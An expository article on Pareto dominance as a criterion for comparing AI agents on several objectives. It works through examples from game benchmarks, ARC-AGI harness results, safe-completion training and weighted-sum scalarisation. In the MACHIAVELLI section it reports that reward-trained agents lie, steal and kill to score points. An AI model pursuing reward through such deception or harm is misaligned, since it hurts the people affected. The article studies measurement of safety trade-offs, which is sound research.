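# Pareto optimality as a design criterion for AI agents with several objectives, and its relation to social choice

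## Pareto dominance between agents with two scores

An option with several scores is Pareto optimal when no other available option is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This condition rules out any option that another beats in this way, but it does not decide between two options when each is better on a different score. Economists first used it to compare states of a society, with one score for each person's welfare. Engineers use it to compare designs, and AI researchers have adopted it to compare agents.

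In current usage, an AI agent is usually a language model that uses planning, memory and external tools to carry out a task over many steps. Developers and buyers want to know more than whether its final answer is right. *MOAE* (2026), a paper on improving agents on several measures together, reviews existing benchmarks and lists task performance, the validity of intermediate steps, operating efficiency and safety as distinct aspects of quality. It adds that these benchmarks mostly measure such properties and do not specify how to improve several of them jointly. Improving two scores jointly requires a definition of "better" that takes both into account, and Pareto dominance is a very cautious one.

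### Where the idea comes from

In a 1906 textbook, Vilfredo Pareto described a position of "maximum ophelimity" for a community, where "ophelimity" was his word for the satisfaction a person gets. Any small move away from such a position makes some members better off and others worse off. Pareto considered only very small moves, whereas the modern definition compares an option with every other option in the set.

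Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, found that the economist Tjalling Koopmans defined "efficient" combinations of outputs in 1951 without mentioning Pareto. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker brought Koopmans's idea into mathematical optimisation the same year, and Lotfi Zadeh introduced it to control engineers in 1963 as "noninferior". Economists had used the phrase Pareto "optimum" since at least 1950, when it appeared in Ian Little's work, but the first optimisation articles Ehrgott could find with the term date from 1970. Efficient, noninferior, nondominated and admissible are all still used to mean the same thing. Pareto's version is a condition on group decisions because each score belongs to a person, whereas in the engineers' version all the scores belong to one design.

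### Policies, objectives and score vectors

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks actions from what it has observed. An objective is one quantity on which evaluators score the agent. Since an agent's scores can vary from run to run, the relevant figure is an average. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) writes J(π) for the list of a policy π's expected returns, one for each objective. With m objectives, this list is the policy's score vector, J(π) = (J₁(π), …, Jₘ(π)).

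Lower values of harm and cost are better. Emmerich and Deutz (2024) note in their university course text, *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, that changing the sign of such a quantity turns minimizing it into maximizing it. Harm and cost are therefore negated here, so that higher is better for every objective.

Take four agents with invented marks out of 100 for success at their tasks and for safety, meaning harm avoided.

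| Agent | Success | Safety | Agents that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | 90 | none |
| Q | 80 | 85 | none |
| R | 65 | 88 | P |
| S | 80 | 80 | Q |

### Dominance and the two kinds of optimality

Let u and v be two score vectors. Then u dominates v when

uᵢ ≥ vᵢ for every objective i, and uⱼ > vⱼ for at least one objective j.

P dominates R because it scores higher on both success and safety. Q dominates S because they tie on success and Q is safer. P and Q are incomparable because Q leads by ten points on success, P leads by five on safety, and Pareto dominance has no rule for weighing one lead against the other. The remaining three pairs (P and S, Q and R, R and S) are also incomparable, so dominance ranks two of the six pairs.

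The requirement of a strict gain on at least one score matters in practice. *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026) describes a program for fitting scientific models. The program's original version omitted this requirement, so it treated identical solutions as dominating each other and discarded good ones.

An agent is Pareto-optimal in a set when no other agent in the set dominates it. Here those agents are P and Q. The Pareto front is the set of their score vectors, (70, 90) and (80, 85). In *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator*, Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the Pareto set, which contains the solutions, from the front, which contains their scores. Other writers use "front" for both. The distinction matters when several policies share one score vector, because they all correspond to a single point on the front.

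An agent is weakly Pareto-optimal when no other agent in the set beats it on every objective. Formally, if v is the agent's score vector, no score vector u in the set has uᵢ > vᵢ for all i. S is weakly Pareto-optimal because Q is safer but only equals it on success, and P and R both score lower on success. R is not, because P beats it on both objectives. The ordinary notion is sometimes called strong, or strict, Pareto optimality to distinguish it from this weaker one.

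Weak optimality is easy to achieve. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) observes that any policy that is best on a single objective is weakly optimal, because no other policy can beat it on that objective. S qualifies because it ties for the highest success score. An agent with scores of (80, 0) would pass for the same reason, which is a poor result for a test that is supposed to take safety into account. According to *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023), multi-objective work conventionally targets the strict kind. Auger and colleagues cite a result that the two kinds coincide when every objective is to be minimised and is continuous and strictly convex, like a smooth bowl, but they can differ for a short list of finished agents.

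Why should anyone care about the front in particular? *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) gives the standard justification. Suppose that the person who will use the agent has some way of turning the two scores into one overall value, that nobody knows what it is, and that it always rises when either score rises. The front then contains the options that could turn out best. Someone who cares mostly about safety will take P and someone who cares mostly about success will take Q, but nobody of this sort has a reason to take R or S. (Finding the front when there are too many policies to list is a separate problem, which belongs to multi-objective optimisation.)

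### Improvement is not the same as optimality

A Pareto improvement is a change from a given starting point to an option that dominates it. Whether an agent is Pareto optimal, by contrast, does not depend on a starting point.

Suppose a company runs R and considers switching to Q. Q is Pareto-optimal and R is not. The switch would raise success from 65 to 80, but it is not a Pareto improvement because safety would fall from 88 to 85. The company may still think fifteen points of success are worth three points of safety, but that judgement does not follow from Pareto dominance. Switching from R to P would be a Pareto improvement, because it adds five points of success and two of safety.

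A Pareto improvement also need not be Pareto optimal. An agent with scores of (66, 89) would be a Pareto improvement on R, but P would dominate it. In a finite set, a chain of Pareto improvements always leads from an agent that is not optimal to one that is. If an agent is not optimal, another dominates it; if that one is not optimal either, another dominates it in turn, and the chain has to stop because no agent can appear in it twice. A developer who has shown that a new agent is on the front has still not shown that it is better than the current agent.

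### Optimality depends on the set

Whether an agent is Pareto-optimal depends on which other agents are on the market, not only on its own behaviour. If P were withdrawn, R would become Pareto-optimal, because Q and S are both less safe than R. If a new agent with scores of (82, 91) were added to the original four, none of those four would be Pareto-optimal.

A Pareto-optimal agent stays Pareto-optimal when other agents are removed from the comparison, and an agent that was dominated may become optimal. Auger and colleagues state the rule for constraints, under which a solution that is optimal in the full set and still allowed is also optimal in the narrower set. The value of a claim that an agent is Pareto-optimal therefore depends on the rivals it was compared with, and a developer who compares a new agent with two weak alternatives can easily make the claim.

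### No exchange rate between the scores

Dominance depends only on the order of the agents on each objective. If g is a strictly increasing function, then g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b, and g(a) ≥ g(b) exactly when a ≥ b. Applying one such function to all the success scores and another to all the safety scores therefore does not change which agents dominate which. *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems* (2018) states this as a lemma for two objectives, and Auger and colleagues prove it for any number of objectives.

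Replacing the marks with ranks leaves dominance unchanged but can change which agent has the best average. On success, the order from the bottom is R, P, then Q and S tied, for 1, 2, 3 and 3 points. On safety, it is S, Q, R, P, for 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. The new score vectors are P (2, 4), Q (3, 2), R (1, 3) and S (3, 1). P still dominates R, Q still dominates S, and P and Q are still incomparable. But Q has the best average on the original marks, 82.5 against 80 for P, while P has the best average on the ranks, 3 against 2.5 for Q. An average treats a point of success as worth a point of safety, so the result depends on the size of a point on each scale. Dominance needs no such exchange rate, which is an advantage when nobody can say how many completed tasks would make up for one serious harm.

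The result has two conditions. First, the rescaling must keep different scores different. If evaluators report safety only as a pass or a fail, with the line at 85, then P, Q and R all pass. Q then ties with P on safety and leads on success, so the rescaling makes Q dominate P. Second, the rescaling must apply to the averages, not to single runs. An agent that scores 9 on half its runs and 0 on the rest averages 4.5, which is higher than the average of an agent that scores 4 on every run. If evaluators take the square root of each run's score before averaging, the first agent has the lower average, 1.5 against 2, even though the square root is strictly increasing.

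### What happens as objectives are added

Suppose evaluators add a third score for low cost, and R gets 95 where P gets 60. P no longer dominates R, and R joins the front. Adding an objective can bring an agent onto the front in this way, but it rarely removes one, because an optimal agent loses its place only if another agent tied with it on every earlier objective and beats it on the new one. The front therefore tends to grow as objectives are added.

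In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) calculate the probability that one of two options dominates the other when their scores are independent and random, with no ties. Each option has probability 1/2 of being ahead on any one objective, and so (1/2)^m of being ahead on all m. The probability that one dominates the other is therefore 2 × (1/2)^m = 2^(1−m), which is 1/2 for two objectives and 1/512 for ten.

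With more than two agents the natural quantity is the number on the front, which Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1978), in *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors*, studied early on. For two scores a short argument gives the answer. Line up n agents by success, best first. The agent in place k is on the front exactly when it is safer than all the k − 1 agents ahead of it. If safety has nothing to do with success, each of the first k agents is equally likely to be the safest among them, so this happens with probability 1/k. Adding up over the places gives an expected front of

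1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which is about 2.9 for ten agents and only about 7.5 for a thousand. With two scores, dominance does a lot of sorting.

*A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2021) gives formulas for any number of scores. They hold for every continuous distribution because rescaling the scores does not change which agents dominate others. For ten agents, the formulas give the following results.

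| Number of independent scores | Chance that one of two agents dominates the other | Expected number on the front, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 9.9 |

With five scores, a typical comparison eliminates two of the ten agents, and with ten scores it usually eliminates none. Comparing more agents helps only to a limited extent. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, show that dominance all but disappears among n random options once the number of scores is well above 2.885 times the natural logarithm of n, which is about twenty for a thousand agents. Allmendinger and colleagues similarly found that, in small artificial optimisation problems with ten yes-or-no decisions each, under 5% of the possible solutions were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven,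 and more than 99% with twenty.

All these figures except the last set assume independent scores, and real scores may well not be independent. One option dominates another more often than the formula predicts when the objectives are positively correlated, and less often when they are negatively correlated. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested twelve models as agents on both safety and task completion, and found a rank correlation of −0.853 between a model's rate of unsafe episodes and its rate of full or partial completion, so the safer models also tended to complete more tasks. Twelve models is a small sample, but among agents like these, one should dominate the other in well over half of the pairs.

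## What a measured comparison on two scores shows

Safer agents also completed more tasks in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, but safety and task completion can conflict when a task rewards harmful behaviour. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that play text-based games in which points often depend on lying, stealing or fighting. It reports both the points and the ethical violations of eight kinds of agent, so we can work out which kinds dominate others.

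### How the steering works

The games come from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenes. In many scenes the player picks one action from a list, and annotators labelled the actions for deception, killing, stealing and other harms. Training an agent takes several hours per game, so Mujtaba and colleagues used ten of the 30 games in the test set. They dropped two games with more than 2,000 scenes and chose the ten that best covered the ten most common types of violation: *Avatar of the Wolf*, *Battlemage*, *I-Cyborg*, *Metahuman Inc.*, *A Midsummer Night's Choice*, *Mysteries of Baroque*, *Slammed*, *Trials of the Thief-Taker*, *Undercover Agent* and *Werewolves: Haven Rising*.

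For each game they trained a separate agent to collect as many points as possible. In any scene this reward-trained agent has a probability of choosing each action a, written P_RL(a). They also trained one classifier for each type of harm, using the benchmark's training games. Each classifier reads a scene and an action and estimates whether the action involves that harm. Its estimates give a second set of probabilities, P_attribute(a), which favour the actions least likely to be harmful. While the agent plays, the steering method mixes the two:

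π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_attribute(a),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the trained agent would lie with probability 0.8, and the deception classifier gives lying a probability of 0.1. With α = 0.5, the steered agent lies with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. With α = 1 the classifier alone decides, and points play no part.

Mixing the two policies amounts to tossing a weighted coin at every choice to decide whether the trained agent or the classifier picks the action, so at α = 0.2 the classifier picks about one action in five. Over a long game, that is many actions chosen without regard to points, which may be why even this mild setting lowers the average score from 29.67 points to 19.2. The classifiers caught about 90% of the harmful actions on average, but harmful actions are rare and most of the actions they flagged were harmless, so steering probably also loses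 some points by avoiding harmless actions.

The method is attractive because it doesn't require retraining the agent. An older alternative, the "harm-penalty" agent, was trained on each game with a penalty for actions that a classifier flagged as harmful. Two further agents use Llama 2 7B, a small open language model from 2023. The plain version is instructed to score well, and the other is instructed to be a good and moral person. A random agent picks any action, and an "oracle" uses the annotators' labels to avoid violations.

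### Which agents dominate which

Points are a percentage of those available in each game. Violations are scaled so that the random agent scores 100, and lower is better.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Agents that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained | 29.67 | 162.05 | none |
| Harm-penalty | 27.65 | 105.70 | none |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | none |
| Steered, α = 1.0 | 11.9 | 94.7 | oracle |
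| Plain language model | 12.84 | 103.58 | steered at 0.5, oracle |
| Ethically prompted language model | 12.39 | 96.98 | oracle |
| Random | 11.98 | 100 | ethically prompted model, oracle |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82.3 | none |

No intervention is a Pareto improvement on the reward-trained agent, because every resulting agent scores fewer points. The steered agents lose about half the points at α = 0.5 and about 60% at α = 1.0. The harm-penalty agent loses only 2.02 points, and the paper gives no margin of error for that figure. If a repeat of the experiment found no loss, the harm penalty would be a Pareto improvement, and a large one, since it lowers violations by 56.

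The oracle reads labels that no agent would have outside the benchmark, so someone choosing an agent should leave it out. Of the other seven, all but the random agent and the plain language model are on the Pareto front. One agent dominates the other in only two of the 21 pairs, whereas we would expect about half if the scores were independent, so points and good conduct evidently conflict in these games.

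Some of the missing rankings are very near misses. The agent steered at 0.5 collects 3.6 more points than the random agent, yet it does not dominate it, because its violations are 0.1 higher. The agent steered at 1.0 fails to dominate the random agent by 0.08 points. Dominance has no tolerance for small differences, and with ten playthroughs per agent, gaps of this size could easily go the other way in a second experiment. (Statistical tests can limit the risk of declaring an improvement that is not there, but they need data on how much the scores vary from run to run.)

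A place on the Pareto front does not by itself justify steering. Mujtaba and colleagues describe their method as steering along the front, and each increase in α does lower both points and violations, so none of the steered versions dominates another. But this is true of any adjustment that worsens one score while improving the other, however poor the trade-off. Moving from the reward-trained agent to the harm-penalty agent lowers points by 2 and violations by 56. Moving from there to the agent steered at 0.5 lowers points by another 12 and violations by less than 6. All three agents are on the front, though few people would find the second step as attractive as the first.

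The paper also reports intermediate settings, which change the Pareto front. At α = 0.2, the steered agent has 19.2 points and 106.0 violations, so the harm-penalty agent dominates it. At α = 0.8, it has 13.0 points and 96.4 violations, so it dominates the ethically prompted language model. A developer who already has a trained agent and cannot afford to train another has to exclude the harm-penalty agent, which puts the 0.2 setting back on the front. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that steering beats training-time methods on ethical behaviour. Steering does produce fewer total violations at settings of 0.4 and above, but it gives up at least 11 points.

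The plain language model's low rank is weak evidence about agents built on current models, because the model tested, Llama 2 7B, scored less than one point more than random play.

### Averages over several agents

Mujtaba and colleagues steered on one attribute at a time, so one agent avoids deception, another avoids killing, and so on. The totals in the steered rows of the table are averages over these agents. They are roughly what a user could expect from picking one of the agents at random, and no individual agent need have those scores.

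At α = 1.0 the paper reports a score of 50.41 for killing and 47.10 for intended harm, yet total violations fall only to 94.7. The gap arises because the low scores belong to different agents, each measured on the harm it was steered to avoid. An agent that avoids killing may still lie. The paper also reports that killing tended to rise as deception fell, and deception tended to rise as killing fell, probably because many scenes offer a lie as the milder alternative to violence.

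The paper reports 94.7 ± 10.1 total violations at α = 1.0, where 10.1 is the standard deviation across the differently steered agents, not a margin of error. A spread that wide suggests that some of these agents have more violations than the random agent and others have far fewer than the average. The oracle's figures, 13.1 ± 1.2 points and 82.3 ± 3.9 violations, are averages of the same kind. The oracle therefore dominates the agent steered at 1.0 only on average, and some individual pairs may well be incomparable.

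Differences between games are larger still. For killing, the reward-trained agent averages 162 with a standard deviation of 190 across the ten games, so a few very violent games probably account for much of the average. Steering at 0.5 lowers the average to 101 and the standard deviation to 22. The paper's significance tests support most of the reductions in individual harms relative to the reward-trained agent, but not those for stealing, spying, trespassing and money. The tests do not cover the small gaps between the other agents, which decide most of the dominance relations in the table.

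### Adding a third score, and a fourth

The benchmark also measures power-seeking, meaning the agent's physical, economic and social influence and its effect on the well-being of others. The agent steered at 1.0 scores 87.9 and the oracle scores 89.4, and lower is again better. The oracle is 12 points better than the steered agent on violations but 1.5 points worse on power-seeking, which is enough to make the two Pareto-incomparable.

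With two scores, one agent dominates the other in six of the 28 pairs among the eight agents. Adding power-seeking as a third score reduces that to five pairs. Adding disutility, which counts how often an agent's actions reduce other characters' well-being, reduces it to three. The ethically prompted language model no longer dominates the random agent, because its disutility is 100.61 and the random agent's is 100. The agent steered at 0.5 also no longer dominates the plain language model. The oracle is the dominant agent in the remaining three pairs, but it has the fewest game achievements, so adding the number of achievements as a fifth score removes those pairs too. With five scores, all eight agents are Pareto-optimal, including the one that picks its actions at random.

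The choice of scores therefore matters a great deal. The definition of dominance allows counting both achievements and points, though they overlap heavily and one could reasonably object. A developer who wants to call an agent Pareto-optimal can usually do so by reporting more scores.

Breaking a score into parts has the same effect. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports two settings of one Anthropic model on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle benchmarks run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. The "Max" setting uses more reasoning than the "High" setting. They tie at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and Max leads by 90.4% to 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2, so Max dominates High on these two scores. But on the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, Max solved eight that High failed, and High solved three that Max failed. If each task is a separate objective, neither setting dominates. High's three wins may be luck, since ARC Prize scores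 only a single run.

### Score against cost

Cost is a natural second score to measure alongside ability. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) compared several models on a combined index of ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came first with 60. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 at about a third of the cost. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 55 at about half of Sol's cost per task, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 51 at about a fifth of Sol's. Each drop in score comes with a drop in cost, so none of these models dominates another. A buyer might still think one more index point isn't worth triple the cost. ARC Prize found a similar front on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025 and concluded that there was no single universal winner.

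A model can clearly dominate its predecessor on both score and resource use. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The times come from simulations.

Costs also depend on when they are calculated. ARC Prize uses retail prices, so a price cut can make one agent dominate another without any change in what either can do.

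### The same model under two test conditions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive games whose rules an agent must discover. Evaluators run a model on it through a harness, which is software that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

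| Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | max | 62.7% | $26,098 |
| Standard | none | 35.2% | $49,791 |
| Provider Adapter | high | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Provider Adapter | none | 96.7% | $23,457 |

ARC Prize tried six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. The lowest score with the Provider Adapter was 96.7%, higher than the best Standard score of 62.7%. The most expensive Provider Adapter run cost $23,457, less than the cheapest Standard run at $26,098. Every Provider Adapter run therefore dominates every Standard run, although all the runs used the same model.

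For a customer who can use either harness, this comparison is valid and shows that the Provider Adapter is better. The results can mislead when people use them to compare models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which mixes the two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%. That is still far above Sol's score, but showing that Astra dominates on both score and cost would also require Sol's cost under the same conditions.

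Sol's result, too, depends on the harness. The Decoder reports that the official test discarded Sol's reasoning after each action. The score tripled when OpenAI retained that reasoning and turned on conversation compression (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

Using the same harness for every model may not make a comparison fair, because the harness may suit some models better than others. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, and The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the official test used an outdated way of connecting to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses separately, on the grounds that the two sets of results are relevant to different questions. This seems right. Anyone who claims that one agent dominates another should name the harness and report any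 change in ranking under a different harness.

Agents are also harder to compare when their scores are close to the maximum. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed five entries above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-6 at 99.95% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. A difference of 0.05 points between single runs is not enough to show that one agent dominates the other, and cost is likely to be the score that separates agents near the maximum.

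### Helpfulness and safety together

AI companies often claim that a new model is both more helpful and safer than the old one, which is a claim of dominance on two scores. A well-documented example comes from OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). Earlier training taught models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The new method scores the model's answer instead. The model may give general information on a risky subject while leaving out operational details, and it is rewarded for suggesting safe alternatives.

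During training, each answer receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, h × s. A clearly unsafe answer has s = 0, so its reward is 0. A borderline answer can make up for lower safety with greater helpfulness. For example, h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 give a reward of 0.72, while h = 0.7 and s = 1 give 0.70. The reward therefore doesn't guarantee that both scores will rise, so a claim that they did needs measurements to support it.

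OpenAI compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. It also compared GPT-5 Thinking, trained the new way, with the older model o3. Human reviewers saw pairs of answers to requests about illicit behaviour, drawn from a sample of 2,000, without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Comparison | Share of answers rated safe, new against old | How often judged more helpful, new against old |
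|---|---|---|
| Experimental models | 0.90 against 0.87 | 0.53 against 0.30 |
| GPT-5 Thinking against o3 | 0.90 against 0.85 | 0.56 against 0.32 |

The newly trained model dominates in both rows, with the large difference in helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues describe the experimental models as matched on safety, and a tie there would still be enough for dominance. The helpfulness figures are relative. The new model's 0.53 is its win rate against one particular rival, so it is not directly comparable with a figure for a third model.

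Automated graders covered about 9,000 requests on a wider range of subjects, but they scored helpfulness only for answers they had already judged safe, so the helpfulness score depends on the safety judgments. Suppose a model gives ten safe answers, five scoring 4 out of 4 for helpfulness and five more cautious ones scoring 2, for an average of 3. If the cautious answers became unsafe, they would be excluded and measured helpfulness would rise to 4. This effect alone cannot explain the reported gains, because overall safety held steady or improved, and the human reviewers compared helpfulness whether or not an answer was safe.

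A finer breakdown weakens the claim for the experimental models. On openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the newly trained model was slightly less safe than its counterpart. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures are probably less severe, which would matter when weighing up the harm, but if safety on these requests is scored separately, the newly trained model no longer dominates. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 in every category and type of intent they examined. But those two models also differ in design, training data and general ability, so the comparison supports the claim that GPT-5 Thinking is safer more strongly than the claim that the new training made it safer.

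## How multi-objective optimisation finds and chooses policies

The comparisons so far started from a short list of finished agents. In training, there are far more possible policies than anyone could list, so the designer has to find good ones before choosing between them. Multi-objective optimisation therefore has two tasks: finding the Pareto front, or enough of it, and choosing a point on it.

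### Choosing before the search or after it

A single-policy method needs the user's preferences at the start. The developer writes them as a scalarisation, a rule that turns a score vector into one number, and then searches for the policy with the highest number. A multi-policy method searches for a set of policies, and the user picks one afterwards. The set should include a best policy for every preference the user might have. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* calls such a set a coverage set.

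If the user's preferences are known and stable, one policy is enough. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mining company that would want several, because it sells two minerals at market prices that change daily. A policy's value is the sum of each mineral's expected weight times its price, so the company would pick a policy each morning based on that day's prices. Interactive methods ask the user about preferences during training, once the agent has learned something about which trade-offs are possible.

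Many developers choose some weights, train an agent, check its behaviour and adjust the weights until the behaviour is acceptable. The *Practical Guide* objects that this is a half-blind search, and that it leaves engineers to make trade-offs that someone else should make, such as the government that owns a reservoir. The effect of a weight is also hard to predict, as doubling the weight on power output does not double the power. In one case the guide describes, engineers trained a controller for a wet clutch with a single reward that covered both speed and smoothness, and got acceptable results. A later study tried several scalarisations on the same task and found better policies.

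### What a weighted sum cannot select

The most common scalarisation is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. Take three policies with two scores each:

- A scores (10, 0).
- B scores (0, 10).
- C scores (4, 4).

All three are Pareto-optimal, since each pair is incomparable. Suppose the weights w₁ and w₂ are non-negative and sum to 1. Then A scores 10w₁, B scores 10w₂, and C scores 4w₁ + 4w₂ = 4. At least one weight is 1/2 or more, so A or B always scores at least 5, and no choice of weights selects C.

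In the mining example, C could be a site with a little of both minerals, and the owner might reasonably prefer it because it partly satisfies two clients who want different things. But a developer who tries to reach C by adjusting the weights will see the agent jump straight from A to B as w₁ falls below 1/2. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary delivery company with a similar problem. Its agent neglects some locations, and when the engineers raise the weights on deliveries there, it starts neglecting others.

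At (4, 4), C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line. If C scored (6, 6), equal weights would select it, because its weighted sum would be 6, against 5 for A and B.

### Mixture policies

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at the start of each run and then follows A or B to the end. This is a mixture policy, and its expected scores are

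½ (10, 0) + ½ (0, 10) = (5, 5).

The mixture dominates C. C is therefore Pareto-optimal among the three original policies, but not once mixtures are on the list.

In a long task, the agent may not need to randomise. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* adapts a 1982 example from D. J. White in which every step offers a choice of three rewards, (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, each reward counts for 0.9 of what it would have counted for one step earlier. Alternating between (3, 0) and (0, 3) then gives a total of about (15.8, 14.2), while always taking (1, 1) gives (10, 10). Alternating dominates always taking (1, 1) whenever the discount factor is above 1/2.

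Mixtures can also change the ranking of the game-playing agents in the previous section. Suppose a developer uses the harm-penalty agent in 45% of playthroughs and the agent steered at α = 1.0 in the rest. On the published averages, this mixture would have 19.0 points and 99.65 violations. It would dominate the agent steered at α = 0.5 (15.6 points and 100.1 violations), which looked Pareto-optimal when the list contained no mixtures. (The steered agents are not themselves mixtures in this sense, because they draw afresh at every action.)

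### Why mixtures rescue the weighted sum

Let S be the set of expected score vectors that the agent can attain. If two policies have expected scores u and v, then a mixture that follows the first with probability p and the second otherwise has expected scores pu + (1 − p)v. So S is convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

It follows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. Take any Pareto-optimal v in S.

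1. Let D be the set of all vectors that are higher than v on every objective. S and D have no vector in common, because a vector in both would be attainable and would dominate v.
2. S and D are both convex, so a flat boundary separates them. In symbols, there are weights w, not all zero, such that w·s ≤ w·d for every s in S and every d in D.
3. No weight is negative. D contains vectors with arbitrarily high scores on any one objective, so a negative weight on that objective would push w·d below w·s.
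4. D contains vectors as close to v as we like. Therefore w·s ≤ w·v for every s in S, which means that v has the highest weighted sum.

Conversely, if all the weights are positive, any policy that maximises the weighted sum is Pareto-optimal, because a policy that dominated it would have a higher sum. A weight of zero removes this guarantee. For example, with weights of 1 and 0, a fourth policy with scores (10, −5) would tie with A, although A dominates it, so an optimiser could return either.

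Maximising a weighted sum with only positive weights can miss part of the Pareto front. For example, if the attainable set is a quarter of a disc with radius 10, then (10, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but any positive weight on the second score, however small, moves the maximum to a different point.

Maximising a weighted sum may still not return (5, 5). That policy maximises the sum only when the weights are equal, and then A, B and every mixture of them also score 5, so an optimiser could return any of them. With any other weights, it will return A or B. The practical approach is therefore to use weighted sums to find the corners of the attainable set, and then to mix only neighbouring corners. If there were also a policy at (8, 8), the even mixture of A and B would be a bad choice, and the user should instead mix (8, 8) with A or with B.

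*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* draws a conclusion that may surprise people who think of the Pareto front as the natural goal. If the user accepts mixtures, or if a weighted sum describes the user's preferences, the corners are enough. A method needs to find the whole front of unmixed policies only when the user rules out randomness and might have preferences that no weighted sum describes. (All of this concerns which policies some set of weights would select. The argument that a rational agent ought to have such weights rests on axioms about preference, and is a separate matter.)

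### When the average is not what matters

Each run of the mixture scores either (10, 0) or (0, 10), never (5, 5). If the user needs both scores in every run, so that a run's utility is the smaller of its two scores, then each run of the mixture has a utility of 0 and each run of C has a utility of 4.

The disagreement comes from whether the utility function is applied before or after averaging over runs. Let G be the score vector of a single run, E the average over runs, and u the user's utility function.

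| | Formula | Even mixture of A and B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalarised expected returns | u(E[G]) | 5 | 4 |
| Expected scalarised returns | E[u(G)] | 0 | 4 |

Scalarised expected returns average the scores across runs and then apply the utility function u. Expected scalarised returns apply u to each run's scores and then average the results. The two agree when u is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For any concave u, which includes the usual functions that reward balance, averaging first gives a value at least as high as averaging last. Fan and colleagues therefore average last, to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every run and only the long-run average looks balanced.

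The right order depends on how people will use the policy. The *Practical Guide* gives the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey matters separately. The individual outcome also matters to a patient who will have a treatment only once. That patient may also object to a doctor who chooses the treatment by tossing a coin, whatever the expected scores.

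This problem affects dominance as well as weighted sums. Score vectors are averages, so a developer who discards every dominated policy will discard C, which is the best policy for a user who needs both scores every time. The usual reason for considering only the front assumes that the user's overall value depends on the expected scores. In 2021 the *Practical Guide* noted that nobody had yet defined a coverage set for expected scalarised returns, and *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) then proposed a dominance concept for this setting. When the utility function is known, a developer can easily fix the problem by adding the function's average as a third objective. C then scores (4, 4, 4) and the mixture scores (5, 5, 0), so neither dominates the other.

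Optimising for single runs is harder. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the best way to continue from a given state does not depend on the rewards already collected. This assumption fails when utility is the smaller of two totals. Suppose an agent reaches a state that offers (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it arrives with (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with (7, 7). If it arrives with (5, 0), it should take (0, 5) and finish with (5, 5), since taking (4, 4) would leave it with (9, 4). The policy therefore has to keep track of past rewards. Fan and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best expected scalarised return when u is the geometric mean of the scores. An efficient method does exist for the geometric mean of the expected scores.

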